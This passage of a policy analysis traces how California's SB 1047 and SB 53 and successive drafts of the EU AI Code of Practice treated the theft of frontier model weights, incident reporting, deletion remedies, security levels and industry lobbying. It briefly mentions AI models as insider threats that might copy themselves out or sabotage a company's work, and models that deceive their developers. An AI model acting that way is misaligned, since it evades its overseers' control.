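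Anthropic asked for 15 days to report incidents, the period SB 53 later adopted. It argued from its experience deploying models that a 72-hour deadline would be more likely to distract the people responding to an incident than to help them.

This argument has some merit. In the first days after a break-in, a company may not know what the intruder took, and its best engineers are busy getting the intruder out. The bill also called for a judgement about catastrophic risk, which is harder than establishing that someone copied a file. But the deadline started only when the developer had good reason to believe that a reportable incident had occurred, and the bill did not specify what a report had to contain, so a few paragraphs might have been enough. Companies already face a similar deadline under the EU's data protection law, which generally gives them 72 hours to notify regulators of a breach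 of personal data.

There is a stronger case for fast reporting of a theft than of most other incidents, because an attacker who has broken into one company may be trying the same method on others, and a warning two weeks later could come too late for them. But the bill did not require the state to warn other companies. Under the June and July texts, reports would have gone to the Frontier Model Division, the proposed new agency, which would have published anonymised versions. After Wiener cut the agency from the bill, reports would have gone to the Attorney General, whose office is better equipped to sue companies than to help them respond to a break-in.

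Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and slightly widened the definition of an incident. By 22 August, it expressly covered theft of the weights of derivative models as well as covered models. In his August letter, Amodei still objected to "overly short notice periods".

Anthropic nonetheless got some relief from a different amendment. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty for a late report alone. The August amendments made this much harder by requiring harm, theft or an imminent threat for a penalty, because a late report does not cause the theft it describes. The state would have had to show that the delay did further damage, for example by giving the thief time to use the model, or that it created an imminent threat. Otherwise the state could mainly have asked a court to order the company to file the report, which would have been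 a weak deterrent.

### Deletion and "Full Securing"

The June text let a court order a developer to delete a covered model and its weights. As with injunctions, this required harm, theft or an imminent threat, and a court could not order deletion for violations before 2026. In April, CalChamber had called model deletion an "excessively harsh" penalty.

In the 3 July text, the California Legislature still allowed courts to order that a model be modified, shut down or deleted, but only if the model itself "has caused" harm or "theft or misappropriation of property", or if it posed an imminent threat. Theft here clearly meant theft by a model, which slightly strengthens the case against reading the same words in the enrolled bill's penalty section as covering stolen weights.

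Anthropic proposed replacing deletion with "Full Securing". The developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies of the weights and store the rest "to a high security standard consistent with best practices". Anthropic argued that deletion was an extreme remedy because it could destroy an asset that had taken enormous time and resources to create.

The proposal would have protected the developer's investment, but it also had some merit as a security measure. Fewer copies leave a thief fewer places to break into. But if someone has already stolen the weights, deleting the developer's own copies doesn't remove the stolen one, and it may keep investigators from studying what the stolen model can do.

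The weakness of Anthropic's proposal was the phrase "best practices", since by RAND's account even the best defences of 2024 could not stop the strongest state attackers. If a model was dangerous enough to justify a deletion order, a court might reasonably have preferred that no copies remain. Anthropic also did not say who would check that the remaining copies were secure, or whether the developer could ever use them again.

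Legislators did not adopt Full Securing, but in the August amendments they removed the reference to deletion that Anthropic disliked. Calvin wrote that the bill "no longer explicitly calls out full shutdown or deletion as remedies". However, the enrolled text let the Attorney General seek an injunction and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge could probably still have ordered deletion, or something very like Full Securing. The Legislature had also dropped the conditions that had limited such orders, leaving courts restrained by the general law on injunctions.

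Calvin presented the change as a simplification that brought the bill closer to existing California law, and did not credit anyone with requesting it. Both Anthropic and CalChamber had objected to deletion by then, so the change at least partly matches what each wanted.

| Provision | June text | Request or objection | Enrolled text | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer rule | Operators identify large customers; penalties tied to the cost of training | Anthropic: delete it. CalChamber: it is intrusive and harms US cloud providers | Kept, with optional limits on personal data and much lower penalties | None with Anthropic; partial with CalChamber |
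| Full shutdown | On 5 June, copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, except under standard licences | CalChamber: it impedes open release | Only models and derivatives that the developer controls | Close, on open release |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | Anthropic: 15 days | 72 hours, but with penalties only for harm, theft or an imminent threat | None on the deadline |
| Deletion of weights | Available after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic: replace it with Full Securing. CalChamber: it is too harsh | Neither remedy named; courts may grant other appropriate relief | Partial |

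### What Newsom objected to

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 without criticising any of its security clauses. His veto message, published by the Office of the Governor, does not mention cybersecurity, model weights, shutdowns, incident reports or deletion. It refers to providers of computing power only once, in a sentence summarising the bill.

He objected mainly to regulating models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also wanted rules to be based on empirical evidence and to take account of where a system was used.

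Newsom's objection to the thresholds is less persuasive for theft than for other risks, though it covered every duty in the bill, including those on security. A model's training cost is a reasonable measure of how much a thief saves by stealing it. How the developer uses the model also matters little, since a thief can use the stolen weights for either basic functions or critical decisions. The security duties would not have covered a cheap model with dangerous abilities, but this would have been a reason to extend them.

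The trade coalition had made a very similar argument about thresholds three weeks before the veto. In its September letter, CalChamber called the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow" because it equated size with risk and left cheaper models unchecked. This may have persuaded Newsom, but the Assembly committee had already acknowledged in June that a model below the threshold might one day be able to cause a critical harm. The committee had proposed letting a state agency adjust the computing threshold for that reason.

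Newsom disagreed with the bill's opponents on other questions. OpenAI and CalChamber had wanted to leave the matter to the federal government, but Newsom wrote that California did have a role in regulating AI's national security risks, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. NetChoice (2024) and seven other organisations had asked him to veto the bill, arguing that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse and that the harms it addressed were "entirely theoretical". Their letter did not discuss any of the four provisions. Newsom rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve.

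He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. This puts him closer to the original bill than to Anthropic's July proposal, which would have given the state little power to act before a catastrophe.

CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill had "missed the mark in key ways". The veto blocked the know-your-customer rule for cloud providers, which the coalition had opposed since the summer. It also blocked the requirement that developers protect their models against theft, though none of the major opponents had publicly asked Newsom to remove that requirement.

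## SB 53 and the change from a duty to protect to a duty to disclose

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect their model weights and to follow what they publish, but it sets no minimum level of protection. A summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, describes the law as Wiener's attempt to step back from direct mandates and reach similar goals through transparency and reporting.

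### What a large developer must publish

Section 22757.12 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The seventh is cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

This covers both theft and tampering, but it is narrower than the sentence in SB 1047. It does not cover an employee who uses a model without permission but does not alter or copy it, or a spy who takes know-how but leaves the weights alone. The law does not define "unreleased", but the word probably excludes only weights that the developer has published, because the law uses a different word, "deploy", for making a model available to customers. On that reading, the framework must cover a model that millions of people use through a website while its weights stay on the company's servers.

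SB 53 counts a developer as large only if it used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train a model worth stealing without having to publish anything about how it protects the weights.

Developers may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

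The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a proper framework, makes a misleading statement about it, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. SB 1047's lowest cap for a first violation was about ten times as high. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a company that ignored one promise for a year might have committed one violation or many.

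### A weak plan that the company follows

Suppose a company writes in its framework that it encrypts its stored weights, requires a password to reach them and reviews its list of authorised staff once a year. These measures might keep out an amateur, but not a criminal group that steals an employee's password. If the company does what it wrote, it has complied with SB 53, and the state cannot use the law to fine it for poor defences even if a criminal group copies the weights.

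Now suppose a rival promises to require physical security keys for staff and to have a security team check every access to the weights each day. The team then skips its checks for a month. The rival has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million, even though nobody stole anything and its defences were still better than the first company's.

A careful lawyer would conclude that a company should promise little in its framework. The company can also withdraw a promise that has become expensive to keep. If the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

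The Attorney General could still argue that two vague lines do not describe an approach to security, and so do not comply. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. This suggests that a frank account of weak security would comply. Customers and journalists could still shame a company whose plan looked worse than its competitors', if the published plans were detailed enough to compare.

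SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the bill Newsom vetoed, because the state can seek a penalty as soon as a large developer breaks its framework, without having to show harm, theft or an imminent threat.

The state may have trouble finding out, however. The law gives it no routine right to inspect a developer's security, and no outside auditor will check. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report violations to the Attorney General and are protected from retaliation. In September 2025 legislators removed contractors from that protection. The committee noted that this excluded outside testers and auditors. They may be the first to notice that a company's defences do not match its description of them.

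### How the text changed between July and September

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure and reporting duties on 8 July. A week later he agreed to amendments from the Assembly committee, most of which made the bill stricter, and they entered the text on 17 July. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), legislators amended the bill again on 2 September and for the last time on 5 September, so Newsom signed the 5 September version.

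| Provision | 8 July | 17 July | 5 September and enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of weight security | In "specific detail", on cybersecurity generally as well as unreleased weights | Unchanged | How the developer "approaches" securing unreleased weights |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | None | $100 million | $500 million, including affiliates |
| Reporting deadline | 15 days, to the Attorney General | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent danger to life | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours as before |
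| Compromise of weights that developers must report | Any unauthorised access, modification or copying | Unchanged | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | $1 million |

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July audits would have checked whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. They would have done less for security than the word "audit" suggests, because the company with the annual staff review would have passed. But an auditor could have caught the rival that skipped its daily checks, and could have reported a company whose promises were too vague to test.

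The cut in the maximum penalty also helped developers less than it appears to. Under the July version, a developer that unknowingly broke the rules without creating a serious danger would have faced a penalty of at most $10,000, and could have avoided even that for a first violation by correcting it within 30 days. The $10 million maximum applied only to a company that repeatedly and knowingly created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. For a first violation of that kind, the cap was already $1 million. The September text lowered the maximum for those repeat offenders, but it raised the theoretical maximum for a minor error from $10,000 to $1 million and removed the right to correct it.

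One provision added in July would have required a developer to disclose whether it could promptly shut down the copies of its models that it owned and controlled, but would not have required it to have that ability. The enacted list of subjects does not include this requirement.

### The argument over publishing security details

In July, the California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of technology trade groups, objected to the weight-security item. It argued that a detailed public account of a developer's defences would help attackers, and compared this to a bank posting online where its cameras are, what procedures its guards follow and when it empties the vault. The coalition asked for "a level of generality" in what developers had to disclose.

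By September, legislators had removed the words "in specific detail". They had also merged "cybersecurity practices" and the protection of unreleased weights into one subject, so a developer no longer has to describe defences unrelated to its weights. In a new joint letter, the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) thanked Wiener for changing the level of detail. The committee listed simpler disclosure requirements among the changes that legislators had made to address opposition concerns. This is strong evidence of influence, because an organisation criticised a particular security clause, legislators changed it in the direction the organisation wanted, and both sides acknowledged the change.

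The coalition's argument was only partly convincing. Some details would help an attacker, such as the name of the software that guards a server. But the July text already let developers redact information to protect their cybersecurity. The coalition also cited a warning from Newsom's working group about disclosing "concrete vulnerabilities". A statement that two employees must approve each transfer of weights does not reveal a vulnerability, and a capable intelligence service would probably expect such a rule.

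The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, raised a related objection in July, that even explaining a redaction might expose a vulnerability. The bill partly addressed this, because a developer has to explain a redaction only as far as its security concerns permit.

Legislators could have avoided much of the conflict by having developers send the details to the state in confidence and publish a summary. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The coalition disliked this too, and warned in September that the office would need to keep the summaries away from criminals and foreign adversaries. The bill already required the office to protect them from unauthorised access, but a state agency that held every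 major developer's security plans would be an attractive target.

### Stolen weights and the injury condition

Both July texts required a developer to report any unauthorised access or change to its weights, and any "exfiltration" (copying them out of its systems). The enacted law counts such an event as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The condition entered the bill on 2 or 5 September, and the later date seems more likely. At a hearing on 11 September, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the bill had returned to the committee because of substantial amendments on the Assembly floor, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The 5 September amendments were the ones made after the bill had reached its final stage on the floor.

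Nobody is on record asking for this condition. The committee wrote that, to address opposition concerns, legislators had limited some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm", but it did not say whose concerns these were. The closest known request came from the Chamber's coalition, which in July asked Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers" and to focus on actual risks and harms. But the coalition's main complaint about incident reports concerned models that other companies had modified and the original developer could not control. Theft from a developer's own servers is a different problem, and the bill described it in one of its least vague phrases, "exfiltration of the model weights".

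Legislators may have extended a condition that was already in the text. In the July text, a developer's loss of control of a model counted as an incident only if it caused death, injury or damage to property. The September text applied a similar test to incidents involving model weights and left property damage out of both tests.

The law's whistleblower chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which still includes a compromise of weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but doesn't affect what companies must report. The difference may be an oversight or a remnant of an intermediate draft. The reporting chapter defines property to include intangible property, so if its definition of an incident had also covered property loss, the state could have argued that a developer whose weights were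 stolen had lost property and had to report the theft.

Under SB 53, a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model and use it secretly for years without the developer having to tell California. If the model then contributed to someone's death, the developer would have 15 days to report the incident after discovering it, which presumably means discovering both the theft and its connection to the death. By then, a warning would do little to help other companies the same attackers had targeted.

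The condition also undermines the 24-hour rule, which applies when a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". A theft of weights is not a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, so a developer that learned terrorists had just taken its model would apparently have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone. A court might try to read the duty more broadly, since the Legislature asked for a liberal interpretation and wrote that reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", but the definition leaves little room for that.

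Some narrowing was reasonable. Under the July wording, a developer would have had to report an engineer who opened a file of weights without permission and closed it again. But legislators could have excluded such trivial breaches without requiring an injury. For models that deceive their developers, the same definition requires only evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 1047 had used a similar test for stolen weights.

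### Fifteen days and twenty-four hours

The 15-day deadline, which matches Anthropic's 2024 request, was in the 8 July text and never changed. The RAISE Act, a similar bill that had recently passed both houses of the New York legislature, allowed only 72 hours.

The Assembly committee noticed the difference and asked whether prompt reports were necessary for an effective response. It kept the 15-day deadline and added a 24-hour deadline for emergencies. The shorter deadline answered the strongest objection to a long one, at least until September, when the injury condition excluded most thefts of model weights from both.

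The coalition accepted that 15 days might be reasonable but wanted flexibility, because a company might not know all the facts by then. The enacted text partly addresses this concern by allowing a developer to file an amended report when it learns more, though the coalition repeated its complaint in September. A first report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use of a model was involved, so a company would rarely need to finish investigating before filing.

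Legislators also redirected the reports from the Attorney General to the Office of Emergency Services. According to the Senate's floor analysis, the office houses California's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the sharing of information about threats. That makes it a better recipient for reports of stolen models, but the same round of amendments ensured that it will seldom receive them.

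The duty to report applies to every developer of a frontier model, whatever its revenue. The penalties section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that concealed a fatal incident would break the law without facing a penalty under that section.

### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the final amendments. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The company said the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and would stop competitors from cutting back their safety programmes to gain an advantage.

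In its endorsement, Anthropic does not mention the weight-security item or the injury condition. It asked for improvements, two of which conflicted with amendments that legislators had just made for the bill's opponents. Anthropic wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and mitigations, while the coalition had wanted less. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, but days earlier legislators had removed the Attorney General's power to revise the definition of a large developer.

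| Organisation | Position | Objections or requests on security | Other objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support | None to the security clauses; wanted more detail on mitigations generally | Would prefer federal regulation |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA | Oppose unless amended | Less detail on weight security; more flexible incident reports; better protection for information sent to the state | Size thresholds, duties for models that others modify, whistleblower rules, penalties |
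| Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Published weaknesses and explanations of redactions could help attackers | Vague definitions, burdens on start-ups, development leaving California |
| Meta, Google and Microsoft | None registered | None on record | None on record |

Meta, Google and Microsoft do not appear on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents in July or September. Trade groups may have represented their views, but it is hard to tell which member wanted what. In July the coalition referred to "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned legislators against giving some companies a competitive advantage. The three companies also had less reason to fight SB 53 than SB 1047. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists Meta and Google among the developers whose voluntary commitments SB 53 would turn into law.

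The opponents' arguments had changed since 2024. In the letters the committee reproduced, the Chamber's coalition no longer argued that California should leave AI safety to the federal government. It welcomed the bill's focus on transparency and thought amendments could resolve its concerns. The Chamber of Progress was more hostile. It considered many of the risks speculative, and its objections would have applied to almost any state law on the subject. It also attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was in SB 1047 but not SB 53, so it may have adapted some of its material from the year before.

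Legislators changed the revenue threshold in the opposite direction from the coalition's public position. The coalition had repeated its 2024 argument that size is a poor guide to risk, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The committee had taken the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic published in July. Legislators raised it to $500 million, which exempted more small developers, yet the committee listed this change too as a response to opposition concerns. Either another opponent had asked for it, or the coalition's members said something different in private. The coalition's public argument was a good one with respect to theft, because stolen weights are just as dangerous when they come from a company with modest revenue.

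### Industry's requests and the working group's report

There are two main explanations for why Wiener replaced a duty to protect with a duty to disclose. One is Anthropic's July 2024 proposal to let developers write their own protocols. The other is the report that Newsom's working group published on 17 June 2025.

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more transparency about developers' safety practices, an incident reporting system, whistleblower protections and third-party evaluation. They did not endorse a bill. Wiener added the disclosure rules to SB 53 three weeks later. The bill's sponsors told the committee that some of the required contents, including cybersecurity policies, "directly mirror recommendations in the Report".

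The timing strongly suggests that the report was the immediate cause. The report also gave Wiener a political advantage that no company's letter could, because Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice he had commissioned. But Newsom had called for more than disclosure in his veto message, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

SB 53 nevertheless closely resembles Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic had accepted three of the bill's four grounds for a penalty in 2024: failing to publish a plan, failing to follow it and making false statements about it. The 15-day deadline is a more specific match. The committee credited many parts of the bill to the working group, but not the 15-day figure, and Wiener already knew from the previous year that a major developer considered it workable. Anthropic's request is therefore the more likely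 source of the figure, though no one has confirmed this.

SB 53 also leaves out the part of Anthropic's scheme that was meant to deter weak plans by making companies share liability for a catastrophe. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. Anthropic thus endorsed a law close to the kind Amodei had warned about a year earlier, which penalizes companies for breaking their promises but not for promising too little.

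The two explanations partly overlap, because the working group had taken public comments on a draft in March 2025. Some respondents said the market for third-party evaluation was immature. The group still concluded that transparency was not enough without outside assessment, because developers alone could not fully understand the risks of their models.

The two influences are easier to tell apart where the report and the bill's opponents disagreed. The Assembly committee added audits in July partly because of the report, and legislators removed them in September to address opposition concerns. The injury condition follows the same pattern. The working group had pointed out that reporting systems in other fields collect "near misses" as well as actual harm, so that governments and companies can learn from them. The theft of a model's weights is a near miss if the thief has not yet used them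 to hurt anyone, and the July text would have required the developer to report it.

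## The security commitment in the EU Code, draft by draft

California's legislators replaced a duty to protect model weights with a duty to describe the protection. The EU Code's drafters kept a duty to protect but repeatedly changed how much protection it required. In November 2024 they left the level to each company. In December they chose SL3, the RAND security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and in March 2025 they made it an explicit minimum. The final text of July 2025 has no minimum level. Each signatory decides which attackers it intends to keep out, but it must also adopt 25 listed defences or equivalents.

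| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of protection | Proportionate to the risk | In line with SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | Enough to meet a goal the company sets |
| Attackers named | Insiders | Well-resourced non-state actors and insiders | The same, with AI systems among the insiders | Non-state outsiders, insiders (including AI models) and others the company expects |
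| State attackers | Not mentioned | SL4 or above encouraged if the company expects them | At least SL4 required if the company reasonably foresees capable ones | Part of the goal if the company expects them |
| Listed measures | Four broad examples | 26 required measures | Illustrative examples | 25 measures, each required unless the company substitutes an equivalent |
| Know-how and training code | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
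| Outside security reviews | An example | Frequent, by an accredited third party | An example | Only if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Openly released models | Exempt | Exempt once released | Exempt once the company decides to release them | Exempt once released, as is any model less capable than an open one |

### How SL3 entered the text

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) covered security measures mainly in one paragraph. Signatories would write a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's counterpart to SB 53's frontier AI framework, to explain how they protected unreleased weights and the unreleased information needed to train or use a model. The paragraph listed examples of what this "could entail", including access controls, screening for insider threats and red-teaming (paying people to attack the company's own systems). It did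 not specify which outside attackers a company had to stop.

SB 53 later took a similar approach, but the November draft was somewhat stricter because it required the plan as a whole to be designed to keep systemic risks below an "intolerable level". The drafters clearly regarded the paragraph as unfinished, since they asked respondents which cybersecurity standards should apply to these models and how those standards should differ from the ones in other fields.

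The first draft drew 354 submissions, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out three weeks after the deadline for comments and was the first to include SL3. It would have required signatories to thwart theft by "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, in line with SL3.

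The drafters said they chose a level "in response to feedback about making mitigations more concrete". They did not say who gave this feedback or whether anyone had suggested SL3. The feedback could easily have come from companies, since a company can more easily tell whether it meets a named level than a general duty. The drafters also said they expected feedback on the level itself.

The December draft gave companies little choice about how to reach SL3. A company's defences "will include" 26 listed measures, ranging from strong passwords to keeping weights on dedicated devices. The drafters also proposed numerical targets, including one that all copies and versions of the unreleased weights should have the required protections.

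### A minimum level with free choice of methods

In March 2025 the drafters kept SL3 but dropped most of the other security requirements. The European Commission's full text of the third draft required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", and repeated that minimum in each of five measures, which covered general cybersecurity, testing, stored weights, access to weights, and insiders. The lists under those measures became "illustrative examples", so a company could have skipped the dedicated devices if it reached SL3 another way.

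The drafters also removed the numerical targets and told readers not to expect any in the final Code. Companies could now prioritize the models that posed the greatest risk. For example, a company could guard a nearly finished model more closely than a copy saved early in training, which would be far less useful to a thief.

The drafters explained in a note below the text that they had received complaints that the security measures were too prescriptive, and had responded with "an outcome-based approach that focuses on the RAND SL3 security goals".

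This approach works best when people can agree on whether a company has achieved the outcome. RAND's experts disagreed about what SL3 required, so a company and the EU's AI Office could have reached different conclusions about the same system. The words "or equivalent" added more room for disagreement. Still, a company with obviously weak defences could not have claimed to meet SL3, and the AI Office would have had an outside benchmark to hold the company to.

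### The final text's "Security Goal"

Commitment 6 of the final Code requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which is nearly the wording of Article 55 of the AI Act. Under Measure 6.1, each signatory defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The final Code drops SL3 and mentions RAND's study only in a reporting rule, as one example of the guidance against which a company may compare its defences.

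The security goal a signatory chooses must cover outside attackers not working for a state, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and it must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities. But the text does not say how skilled the non-state attackers should be. One company could plan for a lone professional hacker and another for a criminal syndicate, and both would meet the requirement to include a non-state threat.

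The list of defences in Appendix 4 partly makes up for this. It sets out 25 objectives, each with a specific measure for achieving it. A company that departs from a measure must achieve the same objective another way and justify the substitute in a report to the AI Office.

A company that relies on encryption, a password and a yearly staff review would probably satisfy SB 53 but not the Code. Its Appendix 4 calls for multi-factor authentication, access reviews at least every six months and an alert whenever someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, among other measures.

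In March a company had to reach a fixed security level by methods of its own choosing, whereas in July it could choose the level but most of the methods were fixed. The final list of methods closely follows the one the drafters had attached to SL3 in December, so a company that carries it out thoroughly may end up near SL3 anyway. The change matters most for a company that does each item badly, because several items apply only "as appropriate", and a company with an undemanding goal can more easily argue that a modest effort is appropriate.

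It is unclear why the drafters dropped SL3. The final text has no notes on changes from the previous draft, and in an accompanying statement the drafters referred to "challenging legal constraints" without giving details. They may have doubted that they could tie compliance with an EU law to a scale from an American research institute when Article 55 required only adequate protection. Another good reason would have been that it is hard to prove a system has reached SL3.

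### A company that expects state attackers

Each version of the Code would have placed different obligations on a developer that had just trained one of the world's most capable models and found signs that a foreign intelligence service had been probing its network.

The November draft would have required the company to plan defences in proportion to the risk, and would have let it decide for itself what the discovery meant. The December draft would have required it to meet SL3. The drafters would also have "encouraged" it to research and adopt defences at SL4 or above, but it could have declined without breaking the commitment.

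The March draft turned this encouragement into an obligation. A company that "reasonably foresee[s]" threats from the state attackers that SL4 is meant to stop would have had to advance research on SL4 defences and implement them. The developer in the example could hardly have denied foreseeing such a threat, and other leading developers might have found it difficult to deny too, even without evidence of an intrusion.

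However, it is doubtful that any company could have complied. Elsewhere in the March draft, the drafters described a model that could automate cyberattacks on the scale of a state. The company in the example needed SL4 defences, but the drafters noted that "such mitigations do not yet exist and are the subject of active research". They wrote that they did not endorse the content of their examples, but this one agrees fairly well with RAND's caution about the top of its scale. A company signing the March text might therefore have promised something nobody yet knew how to do. The AI Office could have accepted steady progress on research, but a careful lawyer would not have wanted to rely on that.

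This was a strong argument for changing the SL4 requirement. It was a much weaker argument for removing SL3.

Under the final text, the developer must count the intelligence service among its "other expected threat actors", and its defences must be sufficient to meet the goal. If it candidly writes that it intends to stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, it will almost certainly fail to meet that goal. It may then be unable to conclude that the risk from theft is acceptable, which the Code requires signatories to do before they continue developing a model. If it instead writes that it intends to stop state-backed groups using common techniques, it may well succeed.

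The Code thus gives companies a reason to understate the threat from attackers, much as SB 53 gives them a reason to make modest promises. The word "expected" adds to the problem. The March draft required a company to prepare for threats it could reasonably foresee, whether or not it had considered them. The July wording seems to depend more on what the company actually expects, although signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which would support a stricter reading.

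The AI Office is better placed than California to resist this. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must normally send the office a report that describes its Security Goal, every security measure it has taken and how they meet the goal. The signatory can redact the report only where national security laws require it. If one company prepares for foreign intelligence agencies and a competitor with a similar model prepares only for criminals, the office can ask the competitor why.

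### Stored weights, insiders and outside reviews

The drafters did not simply weaken the detailed measures between December and July. Some requirements disappeared, others came back and a few were new.

The final text keeps almost all of the December rules on stored weights, including a registry of every device and location that holds weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and restricted physical access to data centres. The only rule clearly dropped is the requirement to store weights on dedicated devices. The drafters also changed the wording on confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights even while the model is running. The December draft required companies to use it "once available and practical", the March draft "if feasible", and the July text "as appropriate".

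The rules on insiders became stricter. The December draft listed background checks and staff training. The March draft added AI models as a possible insider threat, because a model running on a company's own systems might copy itself elsewhere or sabotage the company's work. The final text, in July, kept this and added checks for tampering in the training data and "periodic personnel integrity testing". It also restored a limit on the number of people with the most direct access to weights, which had been in the December list but not among the March examples.

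The requirement for outside reviews, by contrast, became weaker. The December draft required companies to arrange frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The July text requires an independent review only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and each company will presumably judge this for itself. A large developer with a respected security team could reasonably decide that it never needs one. But even a skilled internal team may overlook weaknesses in a system it designed, or hesitate to tell senior managers about them. Companies must generally give the AI Office any available report from an outside review, but they don't have to explain why they haven't commissioned one.

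The final text also protects less information than the three drafts, which all covered know-how as well as weights. The March version defined "associated assets" as any information critical to training the model, such as "algorithmic insights, training data, or training code". The final commitment omits these words, and the storage and access measures in Appendix 4 refer only to the model's parameters, the Code's word for weights. The final Code therefore no longer specifically protects knowledge of how a company trains its models, though its general measures against intruders and malicious staff would still make that knowledge harder to steal.

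### The exemption for open models

The drafters exempted published weights from the start, but they had more trouble deciding when the protection should end.

The March draft required the protections until the weights were securely deleted or there was "a decision to release" them. Read literally, this would have let a company stop guarding its model on the day its managers decided to publish it, even if publication was months away. If safety tests then led the managers to change their minds, someone might already have stolen the weights. The final text closes this gap by requiring protection until the weights are available for download.

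In July the drafters added a much broader exemption. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. The exemption applies to closed models as well as open ones.

The exemption is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is freely available. Without the exemption, a company training a fairly weak open model would have had to protect it from criminal syndicates until it released the weights.

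But the commitment also covers tampering, and the reason for the exemption does not apply there. If millions of people use a closed model that is slightly worse than the best open one, an employee who secretly alters it could harm all of them, and the better open model would not protect them. The exemption still removes the whole commitment, including the measures against sabotage.

The word "inferior" is also hard to apply. A model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens, and Commitment 6 does not say which capabilities count. A company could reasonably point to general tests, and the AI Office could reply that the dangerous capabilities are what matter. The exemption also grows whenever someone publishes a stronger open model, because every closed model weaker than that one becomes exempt.

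### What companies asked the drafters to change

The comment form for the first draft stated that answers would be confidential. Some respondents published their own, but the published submissions are a very small part of the 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. It is unclear what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Mistral individually wrote about SL3, or whether trade groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, DigitalEurope, BSA and ITI addressed it.

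One respondent, the app developers' trade association ACT (2024), answered dozens of questions about the first draft but left every written question on the security paragraph blank. In reply to a more general question, it recommended international standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security management. It was mostly concerned about paperwork for small companies. The December draft referred to ISO 27001, but ACT was probably not the only respondent to mention such a widely used standard.

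Two more informative papers, both on the December draft, are in the German parliament's lobby register. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, marked "confidential", a group of model providers called the security commitment "overly prescriptive" and said it relied on untested controls. They wanted the drafters to delete the measures on stored weights and on access to weights. The providers cautioned that the paper might not fully express each company's views, so it cannot show what any one of them wanted.

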